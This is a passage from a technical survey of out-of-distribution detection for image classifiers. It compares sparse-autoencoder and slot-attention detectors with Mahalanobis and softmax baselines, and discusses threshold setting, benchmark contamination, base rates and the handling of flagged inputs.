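SAID's clear lead on the ViT came mostly from handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. On the digits, SAID had an AUROC of 98.6%, compared with 91.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Without these three collections, SAID's lead over the relative Mahalanobis distance shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.4.

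Using several layers raised the AUROC on every collection. Early layers were best at detecting patterned surfaces and images with added noise or blur, and the last layer was best for some collections of new objects. This fits the suspicion that a classifier's last embedding lacks information that earlier layers contain. The improvement doesn't depend on SAEs, since the nearest-neighbour score gained even more from the extra layers, though it still performed worse than SAID.

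SAID needs less storage than the nearest-neighbour score. With four layers, 2,048 latents and 1,000 classes, the averages take about 33 megabytes at four bytes per number. The most demanding step is training a separate SAE for each layer.

The latents can also help people see why the detector flagged an image. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each latent from the images that activated it most. They then asked the same model whether the labels of an image's strongest latents fitted that image. The labels fitted familiar images more often than OOD ones, particularly in later layers. Because GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged the labels, people would need to check a sample before relying on such explanations.

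### Comparing the shape of the profile

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses almost the same components but makes a different comparison. It trains one TopK SAE on the last embedding of a vision transformer, with 7,680 latents, of which 128 can be active at once. It too averages the latents for each class, and calls the result a class activation profile.

OOD images activated many of the same latents as the class the network mistook them for, but less strongly. Their activity was also spread more evenly across latents, whereas a few latents dominated in familiar images. The weaker activation agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's hypothesis that detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features.

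The score measures the flattening:

1. For the predicted class, keep the 15% of latents with the highest averages.
2. Divide the class averages of these latents by their sum, so that they become shares *Q*ᵢ that add up to 1.
3. Do the same with the new image's values for the same latents to get shares *P*ᵢ.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ). A higher result means a less familiar image.

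Suppose three latents have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the profile for "dog". An image with shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets a score of 0.02, and one with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gets 0.58.

Turning values into shares removes their overall level, so an image that activates all the dog latents at half the usual strength gets the same score as an ordinary dog. The score therefore doesn't reflect one of the two differences that Oh and colleagues found. It also leaves out the other 85% of latents, although strong activity in them can affect it by pushing dog latents out of the 128 that the SAE keeps. Like SAID, it would rate the dog on a sofa in the snow, whose shares match the profile exactly, as more in-distribution than an ordinary dog that activates only one of the two latents.

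Over five OOD collections, the sparse-latent score had an average FPR95 of 41.0%, compared with 43.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance, the best of the older scores tested. Its average AUROC was slightly lower, at 87.3% against 87.6%. Oh and colleagues also report results for MDS++, a newer version of the Mahalanobis score that normalises the embeddings first. It did better on both measures over the same collections, with an average FPR95 of 39.5% and an average AUROC of 88.7%. Using sparse latents therefore gave no overall advantage over a well-designed distance in the embedding itself.

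The comparison also slightly favors the new score. Oh and colleagues tried twelve combinations of SAE size and sparsity and selected the one with the lowest FPR95 on the same OOD collections they used for the final results. AUROC hardly changed between these settings, but the selection could explain part of the 2.4-point lead in FPR95.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the score's average AUROC was 87.2%, below ViM's 88.5%. The score takes little compute to set up. Once the embeddings were available, training the SAE on 1.28 million images took about 17 minutes on a single graphics card.

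The best way to compare latents seems to depend on the SAE. Cosine similarity was the best measure that Karmacharya and colleagues tried, but the worst of the three that Oh and colleagues tried, with an average AUROC of 81.4%. Both teams used vision transformers trained on ImageNet, but their SAEs differed greatly in sparsity. In SAID's later layers, up to 19% of latents (384 of 2,048) could be active, compared with 1.7% for Oh and colleagues.

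### Splitting an image into slots

Recording combinations directly avoids the problem with averages. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) does this with a method called OCO. Its motivating example is a photograph of a dog, which is a known class, and a shark, which is not, in the ocean. An ordinary classifier focused mainly on the dog and classified the image with 52.9% confidence, which fell to 20.8% when the network processed the parts of the image separately. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted that a familiar animal would hide an unfamiliar one in this way, but a single photograph doesn't show how common the problem is.

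OCO finds the parts by slot attention, which divides an image among a fixed number of vectors called slots. A network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. Slot attention then proceeds in rounds:

1. Draw a random starting vector for each slot from a learned Gaussian distribution.
2. Compute how well each patch matches each slot, and apply softmax so that the slots compete for the patch. If a patch matches one slot with a score of 2 and another with a score of 0, it gives them 88% and 12% of its attention.
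3. Update each slot using the patches that gave it their attention.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that each slot settles on one region, ideally one object.

During training, the slots must together contain enough information to rebuild the grid of features. This encourages them to cover separate regions, so nobody has to mark the objects in the training images. A classifier assigns each slot one of the known classes, and the sum of the slots' logits gives the prediction for the whole image.

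Dai and colleagues use six slots. After training, they pass every training image through the network and record how many slots received each label, such as four for "dog" and two for "cat". They store a list of all the resulting combinations that have at least two labels. A new image's score depends on whether its combination is on the list.

Let *P* be the top class probability for the whole image and *m* the highest class probability in any slot. For a combination on the list, let *p*′ be the highest slot probability for the dominant label and *p* the highest slot probability for another label. The last column assumes that *P* is 0.8, the strongest slot gives its label a probability of 0.9, and the strongest slot for any second label gives 0.6. Higher scores mean more familiar images.

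| Labels of the slots | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | *P* × *m* | 0.72 |
| Several, in a combination seen in training | Average of 1 − (1 − *p*′)(1 − *p*) over the other labels | 0.96 |
| Several, in an unseen combination | *m* | 0.90 |

Dai and colleagues derive the middle formula from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence. In the simplified form given here, the formula gives the probability that at least one of two independent labels is right.

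In the example, an unseen combination lowers the score only from 0.96 to 0.90. An image with an unseen combination also scores higher than one whose slots all agree on "dog". This always holds for the same value of *m*, because *P* can't exceed 1. OCO therefore uses the combination to choose a formula, and doesn't treat an unseen one as strong evidence that the image is out-of-distribution.

Caution is warranted because many ordinary images will have unseen combinations. Six slots and 1,000 classes allow about 1.4 quadrillion combinations, and ImageNet has only about 1.3 million training images. The match must also be exact, so four slots for "dog" and two for "cat" is a different combination from three of each. A combination that occurred only once in training still counts as seen, as in the combinatorial coverage measure.

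### Labels in place of objects

The recorded combinations are less meaningful than the example of the dog and the shark suggests. Each slot must take one of the known labels, even if it covers grass, water or a new animal. In one familiar photograph of a kelpie, a type of sheepdog, the slots covering the background were labelled "slug" and "stick insect". In another image, a person's arms were labelled "basset".

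Wrong labels can still be useful if they are consistent. If the network always labels grass "slug", then "dog and slug" will be a common combination in training, and a dog on grass will look typical. But a new animal can go unnoticed if it consistently gets the label of a similar known animal. For example, a penguin may look like an auk, and if all six slots are labeled "auk", the method treats the image as a single object and never checks its combination of labels.

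Many recorded combinations may also reflect uncertainty about one object rather than two objects seen together. Dai and colleagues compared how often pairs of labels occurred together with how similar the labels are in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, and found a rank correlation of 0.43. They take this as a sign that the combinations make sense. But objects that appear together in photographs, such as snow and shovels, often have labels with very different meanings. One would expect a correlation with similarity if different slots assigned different breed labels to the same husky.

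Familiar and unfamiliar images differ in their combinations of labels. In tests on 200 ImageNet classes, 54.9% of familiar images had several labels in a combination seen in training, while 67.9% of the images of wild species from iNaturalist had an unseen combination. Near-OOD images had seen combinations more often than far-OOD ones, as expected if their parts resemble parts of known objects.

With a ViT trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, OCO averaged an AUROC of 86.0% over five OOD collections, compared with 83.9% for the best of nine other methods. With DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, OCO averaged 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best other method. The nine methods did not include the Mahalanobis distance or its relative version, which reached 87.2% and 87.6% on the same five collections in Oh and colleagues' tests. The two teams fine-tuned their networks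 differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it doubtful that OCO is better than the older distances.

Little of OCO's performance comes from the combinations. In the tests on 200 classes, the AUROCs were:

| Training of the slots | Ordinary score | OCO score |
|---|---|---|
| Without the requirement to rebuild the features | 90.8% | 89.4% |
| With that requirement | 92.8% | 93.7% |

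Training the slots to rebuild the features added 2.0 points with the ordinary score, and switching to the OCO score added another 0.9. Part of that 0.9 may be unrelated to co-occurrence, because the OCO score also changes the formula for images with a single label. In a separate breakdown by case, FPR95 improved most on those images.

Detection improved as the number of slots increased to six, then got much worse because additional slots split single objects into pieces. A fixed number can't suit both a picture of one cat and a picture of a crowded street. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that OCO does less well on small objects.

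### Results on similar classes

SAID, the activation profiles and OCO share five of their test collections, so it is possible to compare them on new classes that resemble familiar ones. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000. NINCO is a smaller collection that people checked by hand to make sure that no image shows a known class. The other three collections are far-OOD. The AUROCs were:

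| Detector | Network | SSB-hard | NINCO | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | ViT | 72.6% | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| Activation profiles | ViT | 72.2% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| OCO | ViT | 73.2% | 81.8% | 86.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | ViT | 72.9% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| MDS++ | ViT | 74.0% | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| SAID | ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Largest logit | ResNet-50 | 72.5% | 80.4% | 84.3% |

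None of the new detectors beat MDS++ on either near-OOD collection. On the ResNet-50, SAID did 8 points worse on SSB-hard than taking the largest logit. On the ViT, the three new detectors accepted 77% to 84% of the SSB-hard images (FPR95).

An SAE can only rewrite information already in the activations. If a classifier gives a new breed of dog nearly the same embedding as a known breed, their latents will be nearly the same too. In Oh and colleagues' work, the profiles of two known classes, the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky, had a cosine similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.03 for those of a Shih-Tzu and a railway carriage. A detector that compares profiles is unlikely to notice an unknown breed that is at least as similar to the husky as the Eskimo dog is.

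A network that learned richer features should improve detection. When Oh and colleagues replaced the ViT with DINOv2, the AUROC of their score rose from 72.2% to 76.8% on SSB-hard and from 85.7% to 89.6% on NINCO. OCO's AUROC on SSB-hard was slightly lower with DINOv2 (72.1%) than with the ViT (73.2%).

The teams also disagree about which images a detector should flag. Karmacharya and colleagues count noisy photographs and artistic drawings of ImageNet's own classes as OOD, and report that SAID detects them better on average than the seven existing scores. In one of their tests, Dai and colleagues count the same kinds of image as in-distribution and penalise a detector for flagging them. OCO's average AUROC on the ViT fell from 86.0% to 73.2% in that test, though it was still higher than that of the competing methods. SAID's result on altered images is therefore not an advantage for a developer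 who wants a classifier to recognise a dog in a drawing.

All the results for the new detectors come from the researchers who designed them, but comparing the papers partly checks these results. Karmacharya and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both tested the relative Mahalanobis distance on a ViT, and their averages over the five collections differ by about 0.1 points, so the baseline looks reliable. Both teams also independently found that comparing sparse latents with class averages detects far-OOD images well and does about as well as the relative Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD images.

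## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A score only ranks inputs, so a detector also needs a threshold below which it flags them. The usual way to set the threshold needs no OOD data:

1. Hold out familiar inputs that played no part in training the model or choosing the score.
2. Fix the share of familiar inputs that the detector should accept, usually 95%.
3. Score the held-out inputs and sort them from lowest to highest. With 1,000 inputs and a share of 95%, the threshold is the 51st score, so the detector flags the 50 inputs below it.
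4. Measure the false-alarm rate on fresh familiar inputs, and the detection rate on OOD inputs that nobody used in any earlier choice.

Training inputs are unsuitable for step 3 because models usually score them as more familiar than new inputs. With the nearest-neighbour score, for example, each training input is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. A threshold set from these scores would flag more than the intended 5% of new familiar inputs.

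The number of held-out inputs also matters. With 1,000 of them, the share that the detector accepts in use will typically differ from 95% by about √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. Setting a threshold that accepts 99.9% takes far more data, because only one of the 1,000 inputs would fall below it, and a single odd photograph could determine its value.

This procedure controls false alarms, but not how many OOD inputs the detector catches. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that nobody has a representative sample of inputs outside a system's scope, so tests can compare detectors but can't establish an absolute detection rate. The effect of some simpler checks can be measured. In the paper's example, half of out-of-scope cases arise because a vehicle has left Germany, so a check that detects this 99% of the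 time catches at least 49.5% of out-of-scope cases.

### When out-of-distribution inputs are rare

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and has an FPR95 of 47%, so it flags 53% of OOD inputs. This is a realistic figure. Karmacharya and colleagues measured 46.9% for the relative Mahalanobis distance on NINCO with a vision transformer. For a million inputs, the results depend heavily on how many are OOD:

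| | 0.1% are OOD | 10% are OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs flagged | 49,950 | 45,000 |
| OOD inputs flagged | 530 | 53,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1% | 54% |

If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, the share of flags that are right is

0.53π / (0.53π + 0.05(1 − π))

A better score would barely help when OOD inputs are rare. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 of them, only 2% of its flags would be correct, because the threshold fixes the number of false alarms. The detector may still be worth running, but only if the benefit of catching an OOD input is more than about 94 times the harm of a false alarm.

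AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares one random familiar input with one random OOD input, however common each kind is. The detector's AUROC on NINCO was 87.2%, and it would be the same in both columns of the table. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. For example, two detectors could each receive 999,000 familiar inputs and 1,000 OOD ones. With detector A, half of the OOD inputs score below every familiar input and the other half score like familiar ones. With detector B, every OOD input scores higher than exactly a quarter of the familiar inputs.

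| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 75% | 75% |
| FPR95 | 47.5% | 100% |
| False alarms when accepting 99.9% of familiar inputs | 999 | 999 |
| OOD inputs caught at that threshold | about 500 | 0 |

Moving detector A's threshold from 95% to 99.9% raises the share of its flags that are correct from 1% to about 33%. Detector B catches nothing at either threshold. A developer therefore needs to know the detection rate at the threshold they plan to use, which AUROC and FPR95 may not show.

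### Test sets that contain known classes

Benchmarks count it as a mistake when a detector accepts an image from an OOD collection. This is unfair if the image shows one of the known classes. *In or Out?* reports a check of 400 random images from each of the collections that researchers commonly use as OOD for ImageNet:

| Collection | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
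| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole test class overlaps with a training class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. Other test images contain an object from a training class, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky". Images in the "striped" class of Textures, on which logit scores did no better than guessing, often show zebras. Some of the confident answers counted as errors were therefore correct.

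An ideal detector that accepted 95% of images with known classes and flagged all others would have an FPR95 of about 54% on Species and 40% on SSB-hard. This explains part, but not all, of the 77% to 84% that the newest feature-based detectors scored on SSB-hard.

Such images also lower the detection scores of better classifiers. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a pole at the roadside, which is a known class, and the detector accepted the image. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, and its low confidence was counted as a correct OOD detection.

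NINCO was made to address this problem by checking every image by hand and leaving out doubtful cases. It also comes with artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken camera. Surprisingly many detectors failed on these supposedly easy images, especially those that did well on natural photographs.

A detector's average result also depends on which collections are included, and very easy ones make it look too good. With a vision transformer, SAID's average FPR95 over eight collections was 26.4%, but it would be 38.8% without the handwritten digits, the pictures of clothing and the chest X-rays.

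### New classes and new styles

An OOD collection often differs from the training data in how people took or selected the pictures, as well as in what the pictures show. A detector that responds to style may then score well without recognising new classes. To reduce this effect, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* from 31,807 images in 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as those in the usual ImageNet classes. They removed classes that people can't reliably tell from known ones, such as violas and violins. They also removed all living things because their labels were inconsistent, so the collection can't be used to test whether a detector would catch a new kind of animal.

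Their AUROCs, averaged over 13 convolutional networks, were:

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

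ViM beat the softmax probability by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but did no better than it on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine scores tested beat it by even one point. The last column gives the chance that a sketch of a known class scores as more familiar than a photograph of a new class. This chance is below 50% for every score, so they all usually rated an unusual style as less familiar than a new class. The softmax probability did this least often.

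One photograph of an ostrich illustrates the effect. At first, its ViM score was higher than those of 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in, the classifier still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, but its ViM score was higher than those of only 61.6% of the ImageNet-OOD images.

The researchers also applied detectors to networks with random weights. They argue that an untrained network has no in-distribution, so detectors should do no better than guessing. Instead, detectors flagged blurred images and accepted noisy ones. This test is fair for scores computed from logits, but less fair for distance scores, because they still compare each input with stored reference images, and blurred images differ from those.

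### Tuning on the test data

Many scores have settings, such as the size of a pixel change or the weight of each layer. If researchers choose these settings on the OOD collection they use for the final test, they overstate how well the detector would do on inputs that nobody anticipated. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lee and colleagues tuned the original Mahalanobis score on test samples, so part of its fall in FPR95 on house numbers, from 45.5% to 3.6%, may come from tuning.

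Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared scores without using any OOD data for tuning. They trained the same kind of network on three collections of images and formed 16 pairs of in-distribution and OOD data. No method was best on all 16. One of the methods was ODIN, a version of the softmax score that also changes the input's pixels. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only 3 when they cut the training data to a tenth, probably because estimating a covariance matrix takes many examples.

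They also constructed two sets of points in the plane to show that which score is better depends on where the OOD inputs lie. In one, the OOD points lie far from all the training data and from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while a distance score has 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray training points. There the softmax score has an AUROC of 100%, and the distance score has only 32.5%.

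### Larger comparisons

*OpenOOD v1.5* is a benchmark that applies one procedure to about 40 methods. It uses separate OOD classes for training, tuning and testing, and reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. Some of its AUROCs are:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
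| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ASH (removes weak activations and rescales the rest) | 75.3% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

Of these, the nearest-neighbour score is the best on CIFAR-10 and the worst on near-OOD images for ImageNet, while ASH's ranking is the reverse. Training on artificially altered images also helped. One such method, AugMix, raised ASH's near-OOD result on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%.

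The benchmark has weaknesses of its own. For ImageNet, its designers sorted collections into near-OOD and far-OOD by how hard they were for detectors, so near-OOD is harder by construction. The designers define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has almost none. SSB-hard, which makes up half of the near-OOD group, doesn't meet this definition if two in five of its images show known classes.

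The full-spectrum version of the benchmark adds blurred and noisy images, drawings and newly collected photographs of the known classes, and counts all of them as in-distribution. A detector therefore has to accept a drawing of a known animal and still flag a photograph of a new one. *OpenOOD v1.5* describes this as a significant challenge for every current method. Sketches of known classes have scored as stranger than new classes, which shows why the task is difficult.

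Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a pattern behind the changing rankings. They compared 22 scores on four collections of small images, using several training methods and two designs of network. They sorted the OOD collections into near, mid and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's embedding. Small differences often come from chance, so they report groups of scores that a statistical test couldn't separate from the best one:

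| Task | Convolutional network | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong answers on familiar images | Scores from class probabilities | Scores from class probabilities |
| Near-OOD | Mainly energy and largest logit | No clear winner |
| Mid-OOD | Mainly class means and class boundaries | Mainly reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | Class means, class boundaries and neighbours | Mainly ViM and similar residuals |

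The best score therefore depends on both the network and how far the OOD inputs are from the training data. That distance is unknown in advance, so the shortlist is predicted from measurements of the network alone. The predicted shortlist held about eight of the 22 scores. A random shortlist of the same length achieved 54–81% of the predicted shortlist's improvement over the best fixed choice. On networks trained on ImageNet and on fine-tuned vision transformers, the two did about equally well, so the method seems to work only between similar convolutional networks.

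*OpenOOD v1.5* excludes one of their OOD collections, a resized version of LSUN, because resizing left visible traces that make detection trivial.

### What a detector should flag

Most of these tests assume that a detector should flag new classes. This is reasonable because a classifier with a fixed list of classes is certain to be wrong about anything outside the list, and the flagged images show which classes to add. Whether an image shows a new class also doesn't depend on the classifier, so the same test can be used for every detector.

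Other researchers want a detector to flag every shift, including changes of style. This is the cautious choice. If a hospital buys a new scanner, earlier tests provide no evidence of the classifier's accuracy on the new images, even if most of its answers happen to be right. But such a detector rejects many good answers, and people disagree about how much an image has to change before it counts as shifted.

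Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a detector should flag the inputs that the model gets wrong. Most papers on OOD detection say they aim to prevent mistakes, but test whether the detector recognises a different data set. This test rewards a detector for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) take the same position in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, and call inputs that the model gets wrong "out-of-model-scope". They found that comparing detectors on OOD data doesn't identify the best one for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that even the training data usually contain images that the classifier gets wrong.

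Jaeger and colleagues measure success by the average error rate among accepted inputs as the detector accepts more and more of them. Suppose a classifier's four answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. The error rate is 0 after one or two answers, 1/3 after three and 1/4 after four, which averages 14.6%. If the wrong answer had the lowest confidence, the average would be 6.3%, and if the classifier made no mistakes it would be 0. The measure therefore rewards both accurate classifiers and good scores. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the averages were:

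| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New kinds of object within known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |

Across all the data sets tested, no published method beat simple softmax scores over the whole range of shifts. The Mahalanobis distance did better only on new classes.

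Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky explain how the two kinds of test can disagree. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest logit was 0.7 points better than the softmax probability at detecting new classes but 2.8 points worse at detecting errors, even though every image from a new class counted as an error. The largest logit ranked the new classes no lower than the softmax probability did. Its advantage came from giving a higher rank to familiar images that the classifier got wrong, and someone trying to prevent mistakes would want those images ranked lower.

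Flagging only errors has drawbacks too. The test changes with each classifier, because each makes different mistakes. It also rewards a detector for accepting lucky guesses. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs that guesses on drawings will be right half the time. Finally, as with future OOD inputs, nobody has a representative sample of future errors.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's activations lack the features that the prediction normally depends on. It calls such inputs out-of-model-scope. Guérin and colleagues use the same term for inputs that the model gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), also about aircraft landing, uses it for inputs on which the model isn't accurate enough, and calls OOD detection a rough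 proxy for errors at best.

Which inputs the detector should flag depends on what the developer will do with the flags. It should flag new classes if the developer is collecting training data, every shift from the training data if the developer has to justify each use of the system, and inputs the model gets wrong if the developer is trying to avoid wrong answers.

### Checking a reported result

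Before relying on a published figure, it is worth checking the following:

- **Target.** If the aim is to prevent mistakes, look for a test that separates wrong answers from right ones and compares the detector with the softmax probability.
- **Rounding.** Computers often round high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which erases their order. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that using 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers raised the softmax score's AUROC for catching errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. A new method may have beaten only the rounded version.
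- **Meaning of FPR95.** Find out which inputs the paper calls "positive". If it is the OOD ones, an FPR95 of 47% means 469,530 false alarms for 950 correct flags in a million inputs of which 0.1% are OOD.
- **Test images.** Look for separate near-OOD results on images that people have checked for known classes, and find out whether a familiar class in a new style counts as OOD.
- **Tuning.** The researchers should have chosen all settings on OOD classes that don't appear in the test.
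- **Variation.** A lead of half a point means little if repeated training runs differ by as much. For ASH on CIFAR-10, three runs had a standard deviation of about 1 point on near-OOD images.
- **Conditions of use.** Recalculate the share of correct flags for the threshold and the share of OOD inputs expected in practice. If opponents may adapt to the detector, none of these averages is enough.

### What to do with a flagged input

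The system can decline to answer, ask a person, or switch to a safe state, for example by slowing a car down. Asking a person can take a lot of time. In the example with 0.1% OOD inputs, reviewing all 50,480 flags at one minute each would take about 840 hours, and reviewers who see 94 false alarms for every actual OOD input may stop looking carefully. If they have time for only 1,000 flags per million inputs, the developer should set the threshold to accept about 99.9% of familiar inputs and then measure how many OOD inputs the detector still catches.

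A sustained rise in the share of inputs flagged suggests that the inputs have changed, even when most individual flags are wrong. The detector in the example flags 5.0% of inputs when 0.1% are OOD and 9.8% when 10% are.

Someone should also review a random sample of the accepted inputs, because the flagged inputs don't include the OOD inputs that the detector misses. When OOD inputs are rare, the reviewer may have to check many accepted inputs to find one. In the example, about one in 2,000 accepted inputs is OOD, so a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 60% of the time.

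The developer can add useful flagged inputs to the training data once someone has labelled them correctly. Retraining changes the scores, so the developer then has to set the threshold again on newly held-out data.
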